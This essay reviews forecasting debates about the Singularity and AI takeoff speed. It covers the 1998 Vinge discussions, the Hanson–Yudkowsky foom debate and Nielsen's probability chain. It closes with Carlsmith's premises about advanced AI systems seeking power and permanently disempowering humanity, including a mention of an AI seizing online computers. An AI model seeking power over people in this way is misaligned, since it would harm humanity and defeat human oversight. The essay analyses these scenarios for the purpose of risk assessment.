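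Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would dominate, which is a separate step in the scenario. For the sake of argument, he accepted that machines more intelligent than people would exist within a few decades. But he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and suggested that very intelligent machines might likewise lack the desire or the ability to run everything. They might want different resources, much as people and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in human territory. This matters because people would keep their position only if every sufficiently powerful machine left them alone.

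None of the four lists included alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Bostrom did discuss it, and he expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He could hardly imagine why anyone would choose to build one whose sole purpose was to make park benches. In 2026 developers still can't reliably give an AI system exactly the aims they want, so a bad result could happen without anyone choosing it. Successful alignment, which Bostrom thought probable, now looks like one of the most doubtful assumptions in any hopeful scenario.

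Mitchell Porter proposed a matrix that could combine all these claims. He wanted to collect every Singularity scenario, including those in which it never happens, and find the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption becomes a question, and each question becomes an axis of a grid, so that each cell holds one set of answers. An empty cell is a scenario that nobody has developed. Bostrom's three claims would give eight cells, one of which contains rapid progress, superhuman AI and a partly predictable future.

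A forecaster can use a matrix like this to find overlooked combinations, but it gives no probabilities. Porter made fun of this limitation in his last post in the collection by Finney and colleagues, where he announced that he had listed the possibilities, flipped a coin and discovered what would really happen at the Singularity.

### Human-level AI or the jump beyond it

Vinge reported that, in his experience, most people found human-level machine intelligence harder to believe in than a rapid advance beyond it. Max More was sure that human-level AI would come eventually, but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would quickly follow. Each side saw one major improbability, but at a different step, so someone who shared both doubts would count two improbabilities.

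More accepted that engineers could speed up a human-level AI by running it on faster hardware. Vinge called such a mind only "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at a single human insight. More argued that a fast human-level mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments and cooperate with slower people. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence but have not worked out how to raise it. An AI might think faster than any one of them, but people can also speed up research by dividing it among themselves. More thought that without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

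Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. His first answer was that an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's abilities. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him in 1997. The combined player could work out how to get a queen to a particular square by checking a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI might also perceive program code as directly as people perceive shapes, and so be far better than its creators at improving its own program.

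His second answer concerned feedback. A more intelligent AI can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. In simplified form, suppose that a first improvement of size g leads to a second of size rg, a third of size r²g, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total improvement is

g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the process stops at twice the original improvement, and if r is 0.9, it stops at ten times. If r stays at 1 or above, the improvements add up without limit until something else stops them. Yudkowsky called the stalled case a bottleneck. He used the term "Transcend Point" for the point where the process begins to sustain itself.

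Yudkowsky conceded that More might be right. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could indicate a bottleneck that AIs would reach too. But people don't design the wiring of their own brains. Genes and a much simpler process of neural development do that, so human experience may tell us little about an intelligence that can rewrite itself. He guessed that an AI stuck at the human level would break through within ten years.

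The assumption that Vinge's audiences doubted has held up much better than they expected, and More was right to direct his doubts at other assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, reports that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. By early 2023 the best models were fluent and had broader general knowledge than any living person, but they did little better than random guessing on science questions that required reasoning. Two years later, the best models outscored experts with doctorates on those questions.

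More's own doubt is harder to settle. He and Vinge both spoke of human-level AI as a single point, but AI systems have passed people in some kinds of work while remaining worse in others, so it is hard to say when the jump from human-level to superhuman AI should have begun. AI systems now help to build their successors, so r is greater than zero, although so far this feedback has taken months and years rather than hours. More was correct to treat the jump as a separate assumption, and nobody has yet shown whether the improvements will level off.

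More also doubted that even a superintelligence could change the world quickly. He thought it would need money and allies, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains showed up in their productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". This argument is strongest for work that depends on construction, experiments or persuading people, and weaker for work that an AI can finish inside a computer, such as improving software. More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology.

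### How the Singularity might fail

On 15 September 1998, Vinge ranked the outcomes he thought most likely, adding that it was "really foolish" to bet at that stage. The first was a very hard takeoff, an extremely fast passage to superhuman intelligence, spread across large numbers of small networked devices. The second was no Singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software. Two outcomes tied for third: computers gradually amplifying human intelligence, and "Metaman", named after a book by Gregory Stock, in which humanity and its machines slowly became a kind of superorganism. Vinge's list is among the posts by Finney and colleagues.

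Vinge ranked the possible outcomes but gave no probabilities. With five or more outcomes, the most likely could have a probability of only a little over 20 percent. His second choice shows what he thought could prove his own thesis wrong.

He had already described one kind of failure in 1993. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain. Progress in hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. By 1998 the barrier that seemed most likely to Vinge was in software. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and imagined that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

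E = k × log H

Here H is hardware power, E is the greatest effectiveness that software can reach on it, and k is a constant. With base-10 logarithms and k set to 1, hardware a thousand times as powerful as some starting point gives an effectiveness of 3, and hardware a million times as powerful gives only 6. Vinge did not claim that the formula was true and admitted he had no way to measure effectiveness. The formula also permits more progress than his story suggests, because if hardware keeps doubling at regular intervals, E rises by the same amount each time. For the Singularity never to happen, hardware would have to stop improving before it could support superhuman intelligence.

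Vinge also said what evidence to watch for. If programmers went on specifying their systems exactly and large projects went on collapsing, he would bet against the Singularity. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, it was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. This was a good forecast. Near the end of that period, neural networks began to overtake hand-written programs at recognising images and speech, and today's leading AI systems are large neural networks. Developers choose a network's structure and train it on data, but they don't write its abilities line by line. Vinge had correctly identified an assumption his scenario required: that people would find an alternative to conventional software engineering.

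### The recursive Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Much of the 1998 debate was about whether this trend made an explosion likely. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson quoted a passage by Yudkowsky that he thought was the closest thing to a coherent argument.

The passage starts from the fact that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. At that rate computers would match the human mind in about 2035. Suppose that human-equivalent computers then take over the research. They need two years for the next doubling, after which they think twice as fast and can do another two years' worth of thinking in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

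2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The same behaviour appears in one of the growth equations that Sandberg reviewed, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the level of knowledge, X′ is how fast it increases, and g and φ are constants. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X never becomes infinite. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date. Yudkowsky's example corresponds to a φ of 2, because the percentage growth rate doubles each time the level doubles.

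The weak point is the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. Hanson objected that engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder. For decades computers had made chip designers more productive without speeding up Moore's law, because the designs had become more difficult too. If each doubling takes h times as much thought as the one before, it takes h/2 times as much calendar time. If h is 1, the doublings take four years in total, as in Yudkowsky's example. If h is 1.8, computing speed still becomes infinite, but after twenty years. If h is 2, every doubling takes two years and Moore's law continues. If h is more than 2, progress slows down even though the researchers are getting faster.

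Hanson tested two versions of the argument against history. In the first, the speed of progress depends on the combined brainpower of humanity and its computers. But humanity grew for thousands of years without improving computers, and its population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. In the second, only the brainpower devoted to computer research matters. Hanson believed that the number of such researchers had grown greatly over half a century while the doubling time had not shortened in proportion, although he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He also did not expect the doubling time to halve if the number of researchers doubled the following year.

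These objections count against the assumption that h is 1, but they don't show that it would stay at 2 or above once AIs did the research. Hanson's own work on economic history also leaves open the possibility of an unexpected acceleration. As Sandberg describes it, Hanson divided the growth of the human economy into hunting, farming and industrial eras, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The growth rate was roughly steady within each era and rose more than a hundredfold at each transition. A forecaster in the farming era who extended the trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

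Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, objected to Yudkowsky's description of Moore's law as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the trend included some of the feedback that was supposed to speed it up. Sullivan expected the process to continue but saw no reason for it to become explosive rather than merely exponential.

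Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had written the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that it did not describe a plausible course of events. He agreed that nothing justified an endless series of doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He defended the example as a minimum, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology could raise intelligence, the human record would no longer be a good guide to the pace of progress. Given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could create a superhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

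The reply loses much of the support that Moore's law had seemed to provide, because Moore's law was a measured trend, while the contributions of nanotechnology and better thinking were guesses. Yudkowsky later moved closer to Hanson on the narrower question of speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he estimated that giving chip engineers much faster computers might shorten the doubling time from eighteen months to about seventeen, because computing power was not the main limit on their work. This concession applies only to human engineers with better tools and leaves open what would happen if AIs replaced them.

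### Chislenko's warning

Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, doubted that people were extending the right trend. As a boy in the early 1970s, he had seen his father, a theoretical biologist, draw a graph of the growth of complexity from the first galaxies to modern technology. The doubling time kept shrinking, along a line that reached zero in 2030. The graph greatly impressed him, but by 1998 he no longer expected such a moment.

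Chislenko wrote that people used to watch population, and after its growth slowed they plotted energy consumption. When that slowed too, they turned to space travel, and then to the memory and speed of computers. At each stage they picked the quantity that was growing most impressively, and all of history seemed to lead up to it. Often that quantity was about to peak. He called extending a curve without studying what drives it only "a mental exercise". He had once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

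Population is a good example. Several researchers fitted it to the curve

N(t) = C / (T − t)

where N is the number of people, t is the date, and C and T are constants. As t approaches T, the population approaches infinity. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a paper in 1960 whose title gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, the curve matched the historical figures well, but the population has departed from it since about 1970.

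Vinge accepted that people fix on whichever trend is strongest, but replied that computing power was different because it had a plausible connection with the creation of superhuman intelligence. A forecast that includes a mechanism does meet part of Chislenko's objection. But Chislenko had also questioned the mechanism. If programmers could model a small insect's intelligence and hardware then became a million times faster, the result would be "a lot of very fast insects". Anything more would require better design methods, which would have to come from either slow humans or some automatic process.

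Both men identified something necessary. More computing power has been essential to recent AI, but it helped because researchers had developed training methods that could use it. Training is partly the kind of automatic process Chislenko had in mind, although he was thinking of programs that evolve through random variation and selection. Anyone who believed Vinge's thesis on the basis of the hardware trend alone therefore left out a required assumption, that such methods would be found, even though it later came true.

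### One path is enough

John Clark, a regular on the list, argued that finding a flaw in one route to the Singularity did not rule it out. Hanson had written that progress in AI seemed to depend on many small insights rather than a few big ones. If half a dozen ideas were enough, anyone could write them on a page, and whoever read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Clark replied that even a billion small insights might come quickly if the rate of discovery rose enough. He added that AI was only one path, alongside nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computers, and "you only need one path to go somewhere."

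This disjunctive argument works for the first stage, reaching superhuman intelligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that three independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. But whichever route succeeds, the scenario still requires the later steps that More and Hanson questioned. If superhuman intelligence has only a 20 percent chance of transforming the world within a few years of its arrival, the probability of the whole scenario is about 13 percent. Adding routes can't raise it above 20 percent.

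Clark's routes were also less separate than they look. Bostrom expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress but no Singularity, because people would still have to design the complicated things it could make. Vinge agreed. Nanotechnology would therefore help mainly by providing hardware for an AI or an upload, and the quantum computers on Clark's list are also hardware. Hanson replied to Clark that he would need to hear why the rate of discovery should rise so steeply. A new route would change the speed of progress, which was what they were already arguing about.

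Of Vinge's four original routes, AI has advanced furthest by 2026. Computer networks, another of the four, helped by giving language models the internet text from which they learned much of what they can do, although no network became intelligent itself.

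## Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff, 2008 to 2011

Ten years after the debate on Vinge's Singularity, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the question of speed again on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. This time they argued about one scenario, in which a small project builds an AI that improves itself, and the AI quickly grows from something nobody has noticed into something more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this "foom". In a definition quoted in a later review of the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he wrote that it would take weeks or hours, and that the AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

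Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and both wanted somebody to work on its risks. But Hanson put the probability of the sudden scenario at less than 1 percent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

### What the scenario requires

Neither man wrote out a formal list of required assumptions, but much of what they argued about falls under five.

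| Required assumption | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view |
|---|---|---|
| A few insights bring large gains | About ten more big insights into intelligence may be enough | Powerful systems need thousands of small insights |
| Self-improvement feeds on itself | Past some threshold, improvements set off a cascade | Diminishing returns and other factors usually mute such effects |
| Projects share little | AIs with different designs can't easily exchange what they learn | Information leaks, and rivals copy what works |
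| The project depends little on the wider economy | An AI could take over computers online and order custom proteins by mail | Innovators need suppliers, customers and other people's inventions |
| Nobody stops it in time | Keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but possible | If the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it |

If all five assumptions are necessary, the scenario has a 10 percent probability when each assumption has a conditional probability of about 63 percent, and a 1 percent probability when each has about 40 percent. So two people could differ tenfold on the scenario's probability without either calling any single assumption a miracle.

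The assumptions also share a cause, which is how much a few insights can improve an AI. If a handful can transform it, one team is more likely to have an insight that its rivals lack, the AI is likely to improve faster, and everyone else has less time to copy it or react. All of this is less likely if progress comes from thousands of small insights. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to this point repeatedly.

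### Engelbart's tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, long before most people did, and he led a skilled team for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much,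 because most tools need thousands of small insights that only a large community of builders and users can supply.

Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains, while an AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving the inventor. Engelbart's failure is decent evidence that a head start in useful tools doesn't lead to dominance, but weaker evidence about a machine that could replace the engineers.

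### Past growth transitions

Hanson's main evidence was economic history. *Economics Of The Singularity*, which he wrote for IEEE Spectrum earlier in 2008, has rounder figures than the ones Sandberg later reported.

| Era | Doubling time of the economy | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

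Hanson expected the world economy to double every week to every month if another transition followed the pattern. That is faster than the table suggests, since dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. He probably used a doubling time of about six years, which he describes in his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* as the full speed that industry is still approaching. Dividing six years by 60 gives about five weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives about nine days.

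The same pattern gave Hanson a rough date for the next transition. The hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming began, and the farming economy about seven times before industry. By 2008 the industrial economy had doubled ten times, so a transition might already be overdue. A comparison with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, pointed to about 2075. Hanson thought only a replacement for human labour could cause such a jump, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the American economy.

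Hanson was also forecasting a drastic change, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would control it. He inferred from past transitions that each had spread its gains more widely than the one before, mainly because information had become harder to keep in one place. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. He estimated that farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. Northern Europe gained a lead from industry, but it needed trading partners, and other countries could copy its methods.

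Three events are a small sample, and Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". During the debate he gave a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky repeated his 1998 objection that the human record is a poor guide once faster or better minds take over the research. The essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions the usual defence of extrapolation, which is that people finish projects later than they expect and would predict better from past projects. It argues that using past projects this way corrects a known bias but doesn't show that past trends constrain the future in general. Hanson's figures are therefore a fair reason to take a large speed-up seriously, but a weak basis for predicting how evenly people would share the gains.

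### "What Core Argument?"

As of 10 December 2008, Hanson still thought the scenario had little support. In *What Core Argument?* he took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to all-powerful within about a week. He guessed that this would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, one every three hours. Under his own forecast of one doubling every week to every month, sixty doublings would take fourteen months to five years.

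Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right to him either. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it acquired nanotechnology, and more after that. The next day he added that his core argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. A slower takeoff is easier to believe, but it also gives rivals and governments more time, which weakens two of the other assumptions.

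They also disagreed about the mathematics of feedback. Yudkowsky had argued that when an AI's work goes back into improving the AI, growth should either peter out or explode. In the growth equation from the 1998 debate, X′ = gX^φ, steady exponential growth requires φ to equal exactly 1, and he saw no reason why diminishing returns should be exactly strong enough to produce that value. Hanson answered that economies are full of loops in which growth in one thing speeds up growth in another, and that usually dozens of them operate together and total growth is still exponential. A theorist can get infinite growth on paper by choosing two factors that speed each other up and leaving out whatever slows them down.

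Economies have grown close to exponentially for long periods, which supports Hanson's position. Yudkowsky argued that unchanging human brains had limited the pace of growth, and that an AI would remove that limit.

This disagreement stemmed from one about method. A week earlier, in *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson had argued that anyone can invent concepts to make sense of a distant event, so forecasters should prefer concepts that have already proved useful for understanding nearer ones. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth. Yudkowsky relied on the idea of an "optimization process", something that can hit a very small target in a huge space of possibilities, as natural selection does in producing a cat or an engineer does in designing a car. Hanson thought this idea had no comparable record.

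Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule protects well against clever theories, but an observer who followed it might have missed the first of the three transitions he relied on.

### Antipredictions

If tested concepts can fail, a forecaster needs some other way to decide which claims require support. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, from December 2008, Yudkowsky offered the idea of an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold but follows from spreading belief over a wide range of outcomes. In his example, a reporter asked a man about his chances in a new Australian lottery, and the man said they were fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. He gave winning and losing equal weight, although only one combination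 of numbers wins and millions lose. "You won't win" may sound to him like a confident prediction, but it requires no special knowledge.

Yudkowsky applied this to the speed of a takeoff. A week and a century feel very different to people because of how fast human brains work. A 2 GHz processor core performs about 10^15 operations in a week and nearly 10^19 in a century. That range is narrow when counted in powers of ten, so an AI that takes off at all will probably need either less than a week or more than a century. If it needs more than a century, a faster AI will overtake it. On this view, a takeoff lasting between a week and a century is a narrow prediction, and anyone who makes it has to give a reason for it.

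Suppose someone spreads belief evenly over powers of ten, so that a takeoff of one to ten days is as likely as one of ten to a hundred days. The probability that a takeoff lasts between a week and a century then depends on the full range of durations considered. Yudkowsky mentioned a scale from the Planck time, a unit from physics of about 10^−43 seconds, to the age of the universe, which covers about 61 powers of ten. The window from a week to a century covers 3.7 of them, so on that scale its probability is 3.7 / 61, or about 6 percent.

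| Shortest and longest takeoff allowed | Less than a week | A week to a century | More than a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| One tick of a 2 GHz processor to the age of the universe | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| One hour to 1,000 years | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| One day to 1,000 years | 15% | 67% | 18% |

The probability of a human-paced takeoff rises from 6 to 67 percent, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The choice of scale also matters. Someone who spread belief evenly over 1,000 years would put 90 percent of it beyond the first century and almost none in the first week.

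The antiprediction about the lottery works because a lottery machine gives every combination the same chance. Nothing comparable determines the range of takeoff durations. The Planck scale includes takeoffs shorter than a single step of the computer's program, which are impossible. An AI may also have to wait for new chips, experiments or people's decisions, which is a reason to expect durations to cluster in the human window.

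Carl Shulman, who also wrote guest posts for the debate, raised a similar difficulty in the comments. Yudkowsky had offered the claim that aliens would have no sense of humour as an antiprediction. Shulman replied that useful traits tend to evolve more than once, so alien minds are more likely to share human traits than a random draw would suggest.

Yudkowsky called his own timescale argument "pretty naive". It is a reply to someone who simply assumes that change will come at a comfortable speed, but it can't show that a takeoff would last less than a week, and it applies only if the AI takes off at all. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept proving foom possible and then writing as if he had proved it inevitable.

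The post also gives three possible causes of a fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky noted that any one of them could be enough. Computers might take over the research that improves computers. A small change in design might bring a huge gain, as seems to have happened between chimpanzees and humans. Or an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much hardware. All three are reasons to expect fast growth, but none is a reason to expect that growth to stay inside a single project, so the scenario still needs the assumptions about sharing and the wider economy.

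### The Jane Street debate

In June 2011 the two men debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it.

By now they had reduced much of their disagreement to whether a mind's power comes mainly from its design or from what it knows. Yudkowsky pointed out that people have only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body, and that the five million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees were too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees play no part in science or the economy. He concluded that a modest change in design had brought an enormous gain in mental power.

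Hanson credited culture instead. Language let humans pass on what they learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, so a small difference between two species could grow into a very large one. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because of thousands of particular things. If someone built a city with a better street plan in the desert, few New Yorkers would move there. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine whose function depends on its design.

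In his write-up, Hanson said that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. For the scenario to work, an AI built on one such insight would have to find further insights more efficiently than all the teams that share their results could together. Yudkowsky said in his closing speech that Hanson would be right if intelligence came in many little pieces, developed in many places, so that any one project did only a small fraction of the work. They nearly agreed on what they needed to know, but neither had a measurement of it.

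According to the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky, support for the motion fell from 45 votes to 32 and opposition from 40 to 33. Hanson won narrowly, and many more people were undecided than before.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Two years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a question that evidence could answer. He asked how much further ability an AI gains if it uses its abilities to get better algorithms or more and faster computers, and he called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

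He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key quantity is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to, which plays the same part as r in his 1998 answer to Max More. Yudkowsky described three cases:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. If returns follow a base-10 logarithm, a million units of work yield a gain of 6. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the gain only to about 6.000003.
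- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AIs gradually speed up the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** One AI rewrites its software or gets far more hardware, becomes able to design proteins, and uses them to build its own molecular factories.

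The reactor also shows that k alone does not determine the speed of growth. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level grew that slowly because growth depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that arrive late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast. An AI's rate of improvement would likewise depend on how long each improvement takes to have an effect. A change to software might help within hours, while a new chip factory takes years.

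Hanson's point about sharing fits this framework too. Suppose, with invented figures, that each improvement leads on average to 1.2 more across the field, but only 0.1 of those occur in the project that made it. The field keeps accelerating, but the project would soon stall on its own, so there would be no foom, which requires a k above 1 inside one project.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would prove it wrong. He suggested evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. He did not claim to know the answer, but he turned two vague assumptions into quantities that researchers could try to estimate. Some now do so by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research.

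### After deep learning

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has since tested some of both men's expectations. In 2008 Yudkowsky listed several paths that his analysis allowed. In one that he thought less likely, programmers with only partial understanding would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI could do little to improve itself. He said this would count somewhat against him. Large language models have followed roughly this path, and in some fields they have gone well past average human ability. Big companies with enormous computing budgets built them, whereas Yudkowsky had pictured a small team in a basement and suspected that a desktop computer might be enough for a mind of roughly human power.

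Hanson's record is mixed as well. He had a good deal of hope for Cyc, a database into which people had typed millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky insisted that intelligence was about being able to learn many things rather than storing sentences, and language models, which pick up many skills through one general training method, support his view. But language models also fit Hanson's 2011 claims fairly well. He said that most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, and that future minds would owe most of their ability to content and computing power.

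Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, had learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised much earlier and faster than he had suggested in his debate with Hanson. He remained confident that an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level would take off, but was less sure about anything below that. The speed of deep learning supports only part of his scenario, because human researchers and growing budgets produced most of the gains without an AI rewriting itself.

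Hanson has stayed sceptical, and *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, from Open Philanthropy, records his reasons for doubting a hard takeoff. According to notes on his views from the research group AI Impacts, people could not yet solve all the messy little problems that insects solve, so hardware as powerful as an insect's brain is not enough to match an insect's abilities. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, which introduces a podcast interview, he still considers it highly unlikely that a fast takeoff will end the world. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson's probability of an AI catastrophe at under 1 percent and Yudkowsky's at over 99 percent.

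Hanson's forecasts depend heavily on which trend he uses. On the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one speaker says that Hanson likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated, which is still very small, and that this suggests full automation is centuries away. Hanson's own comparison with the growth of animal brains had pointed to a new economic era by about 2075.

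## Multiplying the steps: Nielsen's and Carlsmith's estimates

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the assumptions behind a sudden takeoff without giving a probability for each one. Other writers have estimated a probability for each step of a forecast and multiplied them using the chain rule. Michael Nielsen used three steps in 2011, and Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used six in 2021.

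Critics accept the arithmetic but argue that people who estimate one step at a time tend to choose probabilities that are too low, and that the error grows with every step.

### Nielsen's three factors

Nielsen wanted to know what range of opinions about the Singularity a reasonable person could hold. Call his three steps A (human-level machines within a hundred years), B (their self-improvement) and C (the transformation of the world). If C needs B and B needs A, then

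P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen asked which values of each factor he could take seriously, rather than arguing for a single one. A sceptic might put P(A) at 0.2, but 0.01 would require a deep insight into how human thought compares with computing, and he didn't believe anyone had it. He thought 0.99 would be overconfident too, because some unknown obstacle might turn up, and he saw at least a few percent chance that civilisation would suffer a major setback within the century.

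| Factor | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Product | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

The top of the wider interval is 365 times the bottom, so the calculation leaves most of the dispute open. Nielsen was more interested in the lower end. Getting down to one in 500 requires the most sceptical reasonable position on all three factors, and one in 500 is still high enough to take seriously when the outcome is the end of the human era.

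The ranges rest more on a general rule about confidence than on evidence about computers. Nielsen cited a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were 100 percent certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. One reader asked why the same method couldn't give a respectable probability to a teacup in the sky. Nielsen answered that a teapot orbiting Saturn deserves a tiny probability, because very few spacecraft have gone there and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. He would accept an extreme figure from anyone who could explain it. But a habit of never going above 0.9 limits the product to 73 percent with three factors and 53 percent with six, however good the evidence is.

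Another reader questioned whether C requires B. Machines no smarter than people could still transform the world if their owners could copy them and run them faster, which is roughly Hanson's upload scenario. If so, the formula gives only the probability of reaching C through B, and a forecaster has to add the probability of reaching C without B.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He focused on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and understand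 the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
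| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his figure for premise 1 on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He invited readers with other forecasts to use their own number.

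For premise 2, Carlsmith expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. He thought these abilities might also emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. His 20 percent doubt came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same jobs.

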